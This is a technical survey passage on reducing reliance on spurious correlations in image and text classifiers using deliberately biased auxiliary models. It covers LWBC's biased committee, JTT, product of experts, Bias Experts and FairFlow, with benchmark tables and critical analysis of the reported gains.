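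The auxiliary model has to be strongly biased for this to work. When Nam and colleagues trained it with the usual loss instead, accuracy on the coloured digits was 49.90%, no better than ordinary training, compared with 74.01% for the full method. The auxiliary model had partly learned to recognise digits, so its failures were less informative.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) proposed a simpler version in *Just Train Twice* (JTT). They train an ordinary model for a limited number of steps and collect every training example it misclassifies. They then train a second model on data in which those examples are repeated a fixed number of times. The list doesn't change after the first stage, whereas LfF recalculates its weights throughout training.

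### Why one biased model may not be enough

Both methods rely on a single model misclassifying the right examples. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, argue that these failures depend too much on incidental choices. They trained individual biased classifiers on CelebA and measured what share of each one's errors were on blond men, the main bias-conflicting group. The share fluctuated widely with the learning rate. Even with a fixed learning rate, it varied by up to 4 percentage points between random initialisations. Which blond men a classifier misclassified also depended on its initialisation.

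Other researchers have found similar problems. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) reports that a biased classifier starts to learn the real class if trained for too long, and may predict too poorly to be useful if trained too briefly (fewer than ten passes through the data in that paper's experiments). *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) reports that LfF was highly unstable on one of the paper's datasets.

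*BiasEdit* (2026) tested LfF on a version of CelebA in which smiling was correlated with being both female and young. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.90% to 51.08%, but in-distribution accuracy fell from 96.62% to 62.15%. None of these three works tested a committee in the experiments described here, so they support the criticism of single models but don't show that a committee fixes the problem.

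### How the committee works

Kim and colleagues propose Learning with Biased Committee (LWBC), which replaces the single auxiliary model with 30 or 40 small ones. They developed it for image classification, so the film reviews below only illustrate the arithmetic.

**The backbone.** Kim and colleagues first train an image network, ResNet-18, without class labels. They use BYOL, a self-supervised method that trains a network to represent differently distorted versions of the same picture alike. They then freeze this network, the *backbone*, and build all the classifiers on top of it, with only two layers each. Training the backbone without labels makes it less likely to learn the correlation between the labels and the spurious attribute. Sharing the backbone also makes a committee practical, since 40 two-layer classifiers require far less computation than 40 complete networks.

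**Random subsets.** Each of the *m* committee members gets its own small random subset of the training data. On CelebA, each subset contains only 300 of the 162,770 training images. Most subsets this small should contain too few bias-conflicting examples to correct the shortcut. In the running example, only 10 of the 1,000 reviews are bias-conflicting, so a random draw of 30 has a 0.99³⁰, or 74%, chance of containing none. Using different subsets also makes the members differ, so their individual quirks partly cancel out.

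The committee members first warm up by training on their own subsets for three to five passes through the data. Without this stage, the initial example weights would reflect the random predictions of untrained classifiers.

**Weights.** After the warm-up, the share of members that classify an example correctly determines its weight:

*w*(*x*) = 1 / (share of members correct + α)

The constant α is 0.02 in all the main experiments. It prevents division by zero and caps the weight. Weights range from 0.98 for an example that every member gets right to 50 for one that every member gets wrong.

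Suppose that a committee of 30 looks at the reviews that mention Spielberg. On each bias-aligned review 27 members are right, and on each bias-conflicting one only 3 are:

| | Bias-aligned (positive) | Bias-conflicting (negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | 100 | 10 |
| Members correct | 27 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Weight of each review | 1 / (0.9 + 0.02) = 1.09 | 1 / (0.1 + 0.02) = 8.33 |
| Total weight | 108.7 | 83.3 |

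The positive share of the Spielberg reviews falls from 91% by number to about 57% by weight.

The main classifier trains on the whole training set, with each example's loss multiplied by its weight. Without the weights, using the name as a cue cuts the total loss on the 110 Spielberg reviews by 56%. With them, the best possible use of the name alone lowers the weighted loss from 133.1 to 131.4, or by about 1%. Because the name now helps so little, the words that express an opinion matter more.

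The formula isn't designed to produce an even balance, so it can overcorrect. If all 30 members were right on every bias-aligned review and wrong on every bias-conflicting one, the weights would be 0.98 and 50, and the positive share would fall to 16%. The name would then be evidence of a *negative* review. A committee can therefore be too biased for a given α, and the developer has to tune the settings to avoid this.

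**Distillation.** As the main classifier improves, some bias-conflicting examples stop being difficult for it. To take account of this, LWBC also trains each member to imitate the main classifier's predictions, a technique known as knowledge distillation. The loss for a member is

*L*(member) = (1 − λ) *L*(own subset) + λ *L*(imitation)

The first term is the cross-entropy on the labels of the member's own subset. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the main classifier's predictions and the member's, only on examples outside that subset. On CelebA, λ was 0.6. Each member still gets its bias from its own labelled examples, and imitating the main classifier only on the other examples keeps the members from becoming identical.

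Suppose the main classifier learns to recognise five of the ten negative Spielberg reviews, and imitation raises the number of committee members that get them right from 3 to 18. The weight of each of these five reviews falls from 8.33 to 1.61, while the five harder ones stay at 8.33, so training focuses more on the harder reviews. The positive share by weight also rises from 57% to 69%, which makes the shortcut somewhat more useful again. If the main classifier went back to using the shortcut, the committee should eventually learn its errors through imitation, and the weights would rise again. How well this feedback works in practice has to be tested.

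Training updates the main classifier and the committee in turn on each batch of examples. The developer discards the committee after training, so it adds no computation when the main classifier is in use.

### Results on images

To see what the committee contributes, one has to compare LWBC with ordinary training on the same self-supervised backbone. Kim and colleagues report that comparison on CelebA and four other datasets. ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes of object, which are correlated with texture. The classifiers trained on it were also tested on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an older network had misclassified. BAR shows six actions, each linked to a typical place, such as diving to being underwater, and NICO shows animals in familiar and unfamiliar surroundings. All figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs:

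| Dataset and test images | Ordinary training, same backbone | LWBC |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA hair colour, worst group | 38.5 | 85.5 |
| CelebA hair colour, bias-aligned | 94.15 | 90.57 |
| CelebA hair colour, bias-conflicting | 66.79 | 87.22 |
| CelebA heavy make-up, bias-aligned | 93.00 | 86.42 |
| CelebA heavy make-up, bias-conflicting | 39.50 | 51.28 |
| ImageNet-9, balanced over textures | 93.18 | 93.04 |
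| ImageNet-A | 34.21 | 35.97 |
| BAR, bias-conflicting | 60.88 | 62.03 |
| NICO, test set | 52.24 | 52.84 |

The result on hair colour is impressive: LWBC raised worst-group accuracy by 47 points and lowered accuracy on bias-aligned images by only 3.6 points. The trade-off was worse for heavy make-up, where LWBC lost 6.6 points on bias-aligned images and reached only 51.28% on bias-conflicting ones, which is about chance level. Accuracy on the bias-conflicting images also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

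On the other datasets, the committee made little difference. It was 0.1 points worse than ordinary training on ImageNet-9 and between 0.6 and 1.8 points better on the remaining three. Kim and colleagues stress larger gains over earlier methods, such as a relative improvement of 18.6% on BAR. But most of that improvement comes from the backbone, since ordinary training on the same backbone beat the best earlier method by 16.4%. On ImageNet-9, an earlier attention-based method called CaaM scored 95.2%, higher than LWBC.

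The comparisons with other methods on CelebA involve different backbones. LWBC used a self-supervised ResNet-18, while the rival worst-group results come from ResNet-50, a larger network:

| Method | Backbone | Bias labels on training data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ResNet-50 | no | 47.2 |
| LfF | ResNet-50 | no | 70.6 |
| JTT | ResNet-50 | no | 81.1 |
| EIIL | ResNet-50 | no | 83.3 |
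| LWBC | ResNet-18, self-supervised | no | 85.5 |
| Group DRO | ResNet-50 | yes | 88.5 |

EIIL infers the groups from a biased model's errors, and group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group using a label for the spurious attribute on every training image. LWBC did well with the smaller network, but its backbone had also learned from CelebA without labels, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the committee. The figures for its competitors have hardly changed since. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) still lists 81.1% for JTT and 88.9% for group DRO, along with 88.3% for a method that retrains only the last layer of a network using images with known spurious attributes.

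Kim and colleagues also argue that LWBC is fairer because its worst-group accuracy is only 3.4 points below its average over the groups, while the gap for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 is 48.4 points. This comparison is flawed because they give the ResNet-50's group average as 95.6%, but four groups with a worst accuracy of 47.2% can't average more than 86.8%. The 95.6% is presumably accuracy over all test images, which gives large groups more weight.

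There is more direct evidence, at least on CelebA, that the weights do what they should. Kim and colleagues measure *enrichment*, the bias-conflicting examples' share of the total weight divided by their share of the examples. For the 110 Spielberg reviews above, enrichment is 43% divided by 9%, or about 4.8. On CelebA, enrichment was clearly higher with the committee than with a single biased classifier. For two sample images, maps of the regions behind each prediction also suggest that most committee members relied on facial appearance, while the main classifier relied more on the hair.

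On BAR, the weights reflected a pattern that nobody had specified. Most training pictures of diving show scuba divers or people falling into water against a blue background. These got low weights, while pictures of people diving from a platform got higher ones.

### Which parts of the method matter

Kim and colleagues tested variants of LWBC on CelebA hair colour, all with the self-supervised backbone. The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations over three runs.

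| Auxiliary models | Training data for each | Distillation | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | n/a | no | 38.5 ± 4.1 |
| 1, as in JTT | whole training set | no | 57.7 ± 11.5 |
| 1 | whole training set | no | 64.1 ± 2.4 |
| 1 | random subset | no | 72.7 ± 11.7 |
| 1 | random subset | yes | 77.9 ± 3.1 |
| 40 | whole training set | no | 78.0 ± 4.3 |
| 40 | random subsets | no | 81.3 ± 2.3 |
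| 40 | random subsets | yes | 85.5 ± 1.4 |

A single auxiliary model with a random subset and distillation already gets within eight points of the full method. A committee raises accuracy further and makes it vary less between runs. Without distillation, going from one member to 40 on random subsets raised average accuracy by 8.6 points and cut the standard deviation from 11.7 to 2.3, as one would expect if the results of a single biased model depend on luck. With only three runs per row, though, the standard deviations are rough estimates.

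Worst-group accuracy rose with committee size up to about 40 members, and adding more had little effect. Distillation helped both a single model and a committee. On ImageNet-9, it also raised the members' average accuracy along with the main classifier's, as intended. Without distillation, the members' average accuracy stayed flat or fell.

The difference between JTT and the next row is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues attribute it partly to their weight formula and partly to recalculating the weights at every step. But with a single auxiliary model, the formula can produce only two weights, 0.98 and 50, so it is nearly the same as JTT's fixed up-weighting. Recalculation therefore seems the more likely explanation, though the JTT results varied so much that the difference may not be real.

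The backbone turned out to be critical. The next table gives worst-group accuracy with three frozen versions:

| How the backbone was trained | Ordinary training | Committee | Committee and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On CelebA with hair-colour labels | 45.2 ± 0.6 | 54.0 ± 27.0 | 61.1 ± 24.4 |
| On ImageNet with its own labels | 28.0 ± 5.9 | 68.9 ± 2.9 | 76.6 ± 4.6 |
| On CelebA without labels | 38.5 ± 4.1 | 81.3 ± 1.4 | 85.5 ± 1.4 |

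Results varied greatly between runs when the backbone had already been trained on the biased labels. Such a backbone may represent gender and hair colour in a way that two further layers can't reliably separate. The general ImageNet backbone did much better, and the self-supervised one did better still. Freezing a language model already fine-tuned on the biased data may therefore be risky when adapting LWBC to text, although Kim and colleagues did not test language models.

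LWBC needs no labels for the spurious attribute in its training data. On CelebA and BAR, however, Kim and colleagues chose the settings and when to stop training by accuracy on bias-conflicting validation images, and assembling those images requires knowing what the bias is. On ImageNet-9 and NICO, they used plain validation accuracy.

This matters because bias labels help most in choosing the settings. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that knowing the groups matters most for selecting a model and less for training it. Liu and colleagues likewise found group labels on the validation data essential for tuning JTT. Developers who select by average accuracy instead can discard the settings that give high worst-group accuracy, as *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* reports for LfF and JTT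 on some datasets.

LWBC also has many settings to choose. The ranges listed for CelebA cover the learning rate, committee size, α, subset size, λ and distillation temperature, and allow 17,640 combinations. Those for ImageNet-9 allow only 60. Kim and colleagues presumably did not try every combination, but CelebA, where LWBC gained most, was also where they searched most widely with knowledge of the bias. They criticised single models because the results depend on such choices. A committee depends less on initialisation but still needs tuning, and they acknowledge that performance still fluctuates noticeably on CelebA.

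### A biased council for medical images

*Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to X-rays and CT scans. Its method, Ada-ABC, trains a set of classification heads on random subsets, as LWBC does, but uses LfF's generalised cross-entropy to strengthen the bias. It then averages the heads' predictions.

Luo and colleagues criticise weighting rules like those of LfF and LWBC because they can give bias-conflicting examples too much weight. A classifier that learns almost only from those examples may pick up the reverse shortcut, as in the case above where "Spielberg" became a sign of a negative review. Ada-ABC instead trains the main classifier to agree with the council where the council is right and to disagree where it is wrong:

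*L* = *p* *L*(agree) + λ (1 − *p*) *L*(disagree)

Here *p* is the council's probability for the correct label, and λ is a different hyperparameter from the λ in LWBC. *L*(agree) is the usual cross-entropy, and *L*(disagree) is low when the main classifier predicts the opposite of the council.

The method is closer to up-weighting than it looks. With only two classes, disagreeing with a wrong prediction means choosing the correct label. If the council is certain and wrong, *L*(disagree) is the usual cross-entropy, so λ up-weights bias-conflicting examples. Luo and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the right decision rule if the council has captured the bias perfectly, but in that case, with λ at 1, the loss is the same as in ordinary training. The proof therefore doesn't explain why the method should do better than ordinary training.

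The experiments are more persuasive. In one, 99% of the pneumonia X-rays in the training data came from one collection and 99% of the healthy ones from another. Luo and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased case higher than a random healthy one, so 50% is chance. After ordinary training, AUC was 99.03% on bias-aligned images and 4.93% on bias-conflicting ones, so the classifier was mostly recognising the source of the image. Ada-ABC brought these figures to 75.11% and 81.20%. Its AUC over all test images was 77.99%, compared with 59.21% for ordinary training and 71.86% for LfF.

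Averaged over seven scenarios, overall AUC was 73.81% with ordinary training, 76.66% with LfF and 80.42% with Ada-ABC. The gains were small or absent in scenarios where ordinary training already did better. One task was to detect a collapsed lung after training on images that mostly showed diseased patients of one sex and healthy patients of the other. In one version of this test, Ada-ABC scored 83.59% and ordinary training scored 83.75%.

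Luo and colleagues did not include LWBC in these comparisons, so it is unclear whether their loss improves on LWBC's weights. Ada-ABC also needed different settings for each scenario, with 2 to 128 heads and λ from 0.1 to 300. In the three pneumonia scenarios, λ was 5, 10 and 100 for training sets with 10, 20 and 100 bias-aligned images for every bias-conflicting one.

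## Biased auxiliary models in text classification

Kim and colleagues tested LWBC only on images, but text researchers have used the same premise since at least 2019, training biased models to find out which training examples a model can classify using a shortcut. They usually train one auxiliary model instead of a committee, and many correct the main classifier's loss instead of up-weighting examples.

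### What changes when the inputs are texts

LWBC's classifiers are built on a frozen image network, so a version for text needs a pretrained language encoder. Kim and colleagues got their best results with a backbone trained without class labels. Language models such as BERT meet that condition because they learn by predicting hidden words. For the same reason, Chew and colleagues assume in their debiasing methods that such models are unlikely to contain a task's spurious correlations. Their comparison of word neighbours before and after fine-tuning fits this assumption. The assumption is less safe for identity words, because a group's name may already be associated with insults in the pretraining text.

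The size of the random subsets is harder to carry over to text. On CelebA, every one of the 300 photographs in a member's subset carried information about the correlation between gender and hair colour, because each shows a man or a woman, whereas a given word is missing from most texts. In the MNLI split described earlier, a random subset of 300 pairs contains on average 16 contradictions with a negation word and two entailments with one, which may be enough to learn the shortcut. But by McCoy and colleagues' count, fewer than 1% of MNLI's training pairs either support or contradict the word-overlap rule. A subset of 300 would contain one or two supporting pairs and usually no contradicting ones. A committee member can hardly learn the rule from so few examples, unless it learns something similar from pairs with partial overlap. The subsets would have to be much larger, and they would then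 also contain more pairs that contradict the rule.

The developer would also have to choose the warm-up length again for text, since the three to five passes that worked on images are only a starting point.

### A test of LWBC on text

At least one published study, *FairFlow* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025), tests LWBC on text. It compares several methods, including LWBC, with its own, using BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 (an early OpenAI text generator) as base models. The three tasks are MNLI, the duplicate-question dataset QQP, and PGR, where a model decides whether a text links a gene to a bodily trait. The stress tests for MNLI and QQP use deliberately difficult examples, and the one for PGR uses only genes and traits that occur fewer than five times in the training data. The study also uses HANS and PAWS, which test for reliance on word overlap, and SNLI and MRPC, which cover the same tasks as MNLI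 and QQP.

Each cell shows two scores, the first from ordinary training and the second from training with LWBC. The first four rows are accuracies and the rest are F1 scores, all in per cent.

| Test set | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 → 83.2 | 88.1 → 84.6 | 80.4 → 74.5 |
| MNLI stress test | 55.8 → 58.3 | 75.3 → 69.3 | 54.0 → 50.8 |
| HANS | 60.7 → 60.2 | 66.4 → 66.7 | 52.1 → 51.0 |
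| SNLI | 80.1 → 80.7 | 81.0 → 81.0 | 75.2 → 71.4 |
| QQP | 89.1 → 89.6 | 92.2 → 91.7 | 84.5 → 80.2 |
| QQP stress test | 59.3 → 73.2 | 63.5 → 63.2 | 67.3 → 61.0 |
| PAWS | 40.8 → 49.2 | 44.7 → 43.9 | 57.7 → 55.8 |
| MRPC | 61.8 → 67.4 | 68.3 → 67.4 | 65.1 → 75.4 |
| PGR | 67.1 → 66.5 | 69.3 → 70.4 | 56.5 → 53.2 |
| PGR stress test | 54.3 → 53.2 | 57.1 → 54.2 | 54.2 → 51.0 |

LWBC did worse than ordinary training in 20 of the 30 comparisons. On question pairs, BERT gained 13.9 points on the stress test and 8.4 on PAWS, but RoBERTa lost a little on both. On HANS, LWBC barely changed the scores of any of the three models.

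These results are discouraging, but a committee might still work on text. Cheng and Amiri took each competing method's settings from its own paper, and LWBC's paper only has settings for images. Tuning the subsets and the warm-up for text might improve LWBC's results, just as extensive tuning may have helped it on CelebA.

### Multiplying the predictions of two models

A common way to use a biased model in text classification is the *product of experts* (PoE). The developer trains the biased model first and freezes it. During training, they multiply its probability for each class by the main classifier's, rescale the products so that they sum to one, and apply the usual loss to the result:

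*L* = −ln *p*(product, *y*), with *p*(product, *k*) = *p*(main, *k*) *p*(bias, *k*) / Σ *p*(main, *j*) *p*(bias, *j*)

Here *y* is the correct label and the sum runs over all classes *j*. After training, the developer discards the biased model and uses only the main classifier.

To see what this does to the gradient, let *z*(*k*) be the main classifier's score for class *k* before it turns the scores into probabilities. Since *p*(main, *k*) is proportional to exp *z*(*k*), the product is proportional to exp[*z*(*k*) + ln *p*(bias, *k*)]. The biased model therefore only adds a constant to each score, and the derivative has the same form as in ordinary training:

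∂*L*/∂*z*(*y*) = −[1 − *p*(product, *y*)]

If the biased model gives the correct label a probability close to 1, the product is also close to 1 unless the main classifier gives that label a very low probability. When the product is close to 1, the gradient is almost zero, so the main classifier learns little from that example.

If the main classifier still gives each of the 110 reviews that mention Spielberg a probability of 0.5, each review pushes the score with a strength of 0.5 in ordinary training. 100 reviews push towards "positive" and 10 towards "negative", so the net push is 45 towards "positive" when the name appears. If we add a biased model that predicts "positive" with probability 10/11 from the name, each bias-aligned review pushes with a strength of only 1/11 and each bias-conflicting one with 10/11. Each group then has a total push of about 9.1, in opposite directions, so the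 net push is zero. The main classifier gains nothing by using the name, because the biased model already accounts for everything the name reveals about the label.

The balance is exact only if the biased model's confidence matches the real proportions. In the previous section, the model trained with generalised cross-entropy put the odds at about 2,150 to 1, which would leave a net push of almost 10 towards "negative". So although making the auxiliary model as biased as possible helped Learning from Failure, it can overcorrect in a product of experts.

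Early versions of this method required developers to know the shortcut. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) gave the biased model hand-made features describing how many words two sentences share. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from about 62% to 68% and lowered it on MNLI by 1.6 points.

Ravuru and Srivastava recently tested the product of experts again with features that their automated search found. On HANS, BERT improved from 52.4% to 63.8%, though with a standard deviation of 4.1 points over three runs. RoBERTa improved from 74.5% to 78.0%. On CivilComments, the method raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 66.0% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 64.9%.

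A cruder biased model did better on CivilComments. When Ravuru and Srivastava gave it only the ten words with the highest PMI, all of them insults, BERT's worst-group accuracy reached 69.3%. With the automatically found features instead, BERT was more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities but less accurate on toxic ones. Ravuru and Srivastava think these features suppressed the link between identity and toxicity more strongly, so BERT missed more abuse aimed at those groups.

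### Few examples, few parameters or few steps

When nobody knows the shortcut, the developer can limit the auxiliary model so that it learns only the easiest patterns. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, train it on a small part of the training set. LWBC later did the same with each committee member.

*Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) limits the auxiliary model's capacity. A small network is less able to learn the complicated patterns that the real task requires, so it relies more on shortcuts. One later method that builds on this idea pairs a main classifier of 110 million parameters with auxiliary models of 4 million.

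That method is Bias Experts, which Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, compared with its predecessors. All the main classifiers are BERT, and the figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 63.1 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
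| Few examples, weighting | 82.3 | 69.7 | 87.1 | 65.5 | 85.2 | 57.4 |
| Few examples, product of experts | 81.9 | 66.8 | 85.9 | 65.8 | 86.1 | 56.3 |
| Few examples, confidence regularisation | 84.3 | 67.1 | 87.6 | 66.0 | 89.0 | 43.0 |
| Small network, product of experts | 83.3 | 67.9 | 84.8 | 65.7 | 88.0 | 46.4 |
| Bias Experts | 82.7 | 72.6 | 85.6 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 58.1 |

The methods in the three rows with few examples restrict the auxiliary model in the same way but use its predictions differently. Weighting reduces the loss on examples that are easy for the auxiliary model. Confidence regularisation makes the main classifier less certain where the auxiliary model is certain. On question pairs, weighting gained 14 points more than confidence regularisation on PAWS but lost almost four points more on QQP.

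Just Train Twice (JTT), introduced in the previous section, limits the number of steps for which the first model is trained. If the first model's errors were exactly the 10 negative Spielberg reviews and each appeared 10 times in the second model's training data, the name would no longer predict the label. But the list of errors depends on when the first model stops training, and every error gets the same weight, whether the model was nearly right or completely wrong.

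JTT's results on text are mixed. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained models on MNLI and tested them on SNLI, JTT lowered BERT's accuracy from 80.1% to 75.4% and RoBERTa's from 84.3% to 81.9%. They left JTT out of their CivilComments experiments because BERT's error rate of about 3% was too low for the up-weighting to work. Stopping the first model's training earlier would produce more errors, but the developer would have to choose when to stop.

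Some examples on JTT's list of errors are mislabeled. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) removed outliers from the list and improved accuracy on the worst-performing MNLI group, neutral pairs with a negation word. In a sample of 100 removed examples, 10 had the wrong label, compared with 4 in a sample of 100 that stayed on the list. On FEVER, the removal mostly affected other groups.

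JTT also seems to leave much of the bias in place, at least on toxic comments. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) applied a further correction to models debiased with JTT, and their worst-group accuracy rose by another 3.4% on MNLI and 14.8% on CivilComments.

### Bias Experts: one binary classifier per class

Like LWBC, Bias Experts trains several auxiliary models. Each Bias Experts model specialises in one class, whereas LWBC members differ mainly in the random subset they are trained on. For MNLI, Bias Experts trains three models, one each to separate contradictions, entailments and neutral pairs from the other classes.

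Jeon and colleagues chose this design because they think the usual multi-class objective makes an auxiliary model less biased than it should be. They give two reasons. First, earlier theoretical work suggests that having more classes reduces overfitting, but an auxiliary model is meant to overfit to a shortcut. Second, the class probabilities must sum to one, so lowering one raises the others. A model can therefore become confident in a class because the other classes seem unlikely, without having found a shortcut for that class.

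To test this, they compared models trained with the two objectives. On MNLI, they used pairs whose premise contains every word of the hypothesis, counting entailments as bias-aligned and the rest as bias-conflicting. On FEVER, they used claims containing word pairs that are typical of refuted claims. The multi-class model became confident on the bias-aligned examples more slowly than the binary models and was still less confident at the end of training. On the bias-conflicting examples, its confidence rose earlier and further. Because the difference went in opposite directions for the two groups, it can't be explained by the binary models being more confident overall.

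The method works in three steps.

1. Train a small multi-class auxiliary model.
2. Train one binary expert per class, using the auxiliary model's confidence to weight the examples.
3. Turn the experts' outputs into one set of class probabilities and train the main classifier with a product of experts, plus 0.3 times the ordinary loss.

In the second step, let *s* be an expert's probability that an example belongs to its class and *q* the auxiliary model's probability for the correct label. The expert's loss on an example is

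−*q*^α ln *s* if the example belongs to its class, and −(1 − *q*)^α ln(1 − *s*) if it doesn't.

The entailment expert thus gives more weight to easy entailments, which are likely to show word overlap. It also gives more weight to difficult examples from the other classes, so that it doesn't learn those classes' shortcuts. Otherwise, the expert for neutral pairs could learn that a pair with neither overlap nor negation is probably neutral, which just reverses the other two shortcuts. The weighting is mild. With the α of 0.2 that Jeon and colleagues used for MNLI, an easy entailment with a *q* of 0.9 keeps 98% of its weight and a hard one with a *q* of 0.1 keeps 63%.

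The experts are much more confident than the small multi-class model of Sanh and colleagues on pairs that follow a shortcut. In one pair, the hypothesis is "There's no way to keep you from being punished" and the premise is that there is one way. The multi-class model gave "contradiction" a probability of 65.4%, while the experts gave it 86.2%.

Bias Experts has the highest score in the table above on HANS, FEVER Symmetric and PAWS. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, it raised accuracy from 52.4% to 83.7% for the word-overlap shortcut, from 10.0% to 26.4% for the shortcut based on unbroken stretches of words, and from 17.8% to 45.2% for the one based on grammatical constituents. The last two accuracies are still below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the pairs where the shortcuts work fell from 99.4% to 93.5%.

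The tests with parts of the method removed come closest to showing whether having more auxiliary models helps on text:

| Auxiliary models | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Three binary experts, weighted | 82.7 | 72.6 |
| Three binary experts, unweighted | 82.8 | 70.0 |
| Three multi-class models, weighted | 83.0 | 68.5 |
| Neither binary experts nor weighting | 83.1 | 67.9 |

Three multi-class models reached 68.5% on HANS, 0.6 points more than the single small model of Sanh and colleagues (67.9%, also the figure in the last row). Replacing the three models with binary experts added another 4.1 points, so the gain came more from what each model learned than from the number of models. This comparison doesn't test LWBC's committee, because its members also differ in their training data and learn from the main classifier.

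On FEVER, Jeon and colleagues report that removing the weighting lowered accuracy on the Symmetric set from 68.1% to 66.9%. But they had set α to 0.01 for that task, so there was hardly any weighting to remove. At that value, even an example in the expert's own class with a *q* of 0.001 keeps 93% of its weight. The Symmetric set also has only 712 pairs, so the 1.2-point drop amounts to about nine pairs and is probably due to chance. Other differences of one or two points on this test are therefore hard to interpret. The lead on PAWS is even smaller, at about five of 677 pairs.

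The binary experts add nothing when the task itself has two classes, as in QQP. Jeon and colleagues note that only the weighting can help on such tasks. The same would be true of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, or comments as toxic or not.

The Bias Experts paper does not compare its method with LWBC on text. On images, adding the experts to LWBC raised accuracy from 62.0% to 64.2% on BAR and from 52.8% to 54.1% on NICO.

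### FairFlow: staying undecided on a damaged input

Cheng and Amiri's own method, FairFlow, uses damaged inputs instead of looking for examples that a biased model gets right. The damage is so severe that only a shortcut could still give an answer, and FairFlow trains the classifier to treat all labels as equally likely. For example, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis "The children are not having fun" should give each of the three MNLI labels a probability of one third.

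FairFlow creates these *biased views* in two ways. It can change the text by shuffling the words, removing the premise or the hypothesis, or dropping half the tokens at random. It can also keep the text unchanged and weaken the encoder by using only its first two layers or setting 90% of its final representation to zero. The weakened encoder takes the place of a separate auxiliary model.

The training loss is the usual cross-entropy plus 0.1 times a contrastive loss, which pulls the class scores of examples in the same group together and pushes those of different groups apart:

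*L*(debias) = −Σ(*i*) 1/|*G*(*i*)| Σ(*j* in *G*(*i*)) ln [exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ / τ) / Σ(*k* ≠ *i*) exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₖ / τ)]

Here *z*ᵢ contains the class scores of example *i*, *G*(*i*) is its group, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates the groups. Intact examples form one group per label. All damaged examples form another group, together with an artificial example whose prediction is spread evenly over the labels, which pulls the group's predictions towards an even spread. MASKER's third loss has a similar aim, as it also penalises confident predictions when most of the text is missing.

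The next table averages the results over BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 and over the tasks:

| Method | Same source as training data | Stress tests | HANS and PAWS | SNLI and MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.1 | 60.1 | 53.7 | 71.9 |
| LWBC | 77.0 | 59.3 | 54.5 | 73.8 |
| Product of experts | 78.3 | 59.8 | 56.8 | 74.0 |
| IEGDB | 78.6 | 60.1 | 57.9 | 73.2 |
| READ | 76.9 | 60.9 | 58.5 | 71.7 |
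| FairFlow | 80.5 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 76.0 |

The product of experts here uses a biased model that takes only the hypothesis as input. READ combines a main model and a biased model in their attention layers. IEGDB uses an ensemble of 50 biased classifiers, so it is also similar to the committee.

FairFlow was the only method to improve on ordinary training in all four columns, and Cheng and Amiri report that it lengthened training on MNLI only from 4.2 to 4.9 hours. The size of its advantage is less certain. They report an average gain of 10.2 points on stress tests, but the averages above show a gain of 4.6 points over ordinary training. On HANS, they report 68.4% for FairFlow and only 67.2% for IEGDB, which had no published code for them to work from. IEGDB's developers had reported 72.4% with BERT. The comparison also leaves out Bias Experts, for which Jeon and colleagues report 72.6%.

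Scores on HANS are hard to compare across papers because the baseline varies. After ordinary training on MNLI, BERT scored 52.4% in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments and 62.4% in Jeon and colleagues' table. Cheng and Amiri give 60.7% in one table and 56.2% in another, so FairFlow's gain with BERT is either 7.7 or 12.2 points.

Each biased view alone produced most of the gain. BERT's score on HANS rose from 56.2% to 63.9% with only the shuffled words and to 66.5% with only the damaged representation, compared with 68.4% with all the views together. This fits the paper's argument that the views capture partly different biases, but the views evidently overlap a lot.

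A model should be undecided when it sees only one sentence of a pair. It is less clear that it should be undecided about half a film review, which often contains enough to tell whether the critic liked the film. Cheng and Amiri acknowledge that part of an input can be sufficient in some tasks, but argue that training a model to be undecided on partial inputs still reduces the risk of relying on partial information. They didn't test this training on sentiment or toxicity.

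### Cooperative training on medical text

A 2026 method takes its two-model design from Learning from Failure but reverses the weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating bias in multilabel medical text classification*, propose CoDeNet for texts that can have several labels at once, such as symptoms of depression. The main classifier first trains in the ordinary way. A second model with the same architecture then joins it and learns with generalised cross-entropy. The main classifier's loss on each example gets the weight

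*W*(*x*) = 1 − *L*(second) / [*L*(main) + *L*(second)]

Learning from Failure uses the fraction on the right as its weight, so CoDeNet uses one minus that weight. If the second model's loss on a positive Spielberg review is 0.01 and the main classifier's is 0.5, Learning from Failure gives the review a weight of 0.02 and CoDeNet gives it 0.98. CoDeNet therefore emphasises examples that follow any shortcut the second model has learned. The paper justifies this on the grounds that confidently predicted examples have cleaner patterns and fewer labelling errors, which concerns noise more than spurious correlations.

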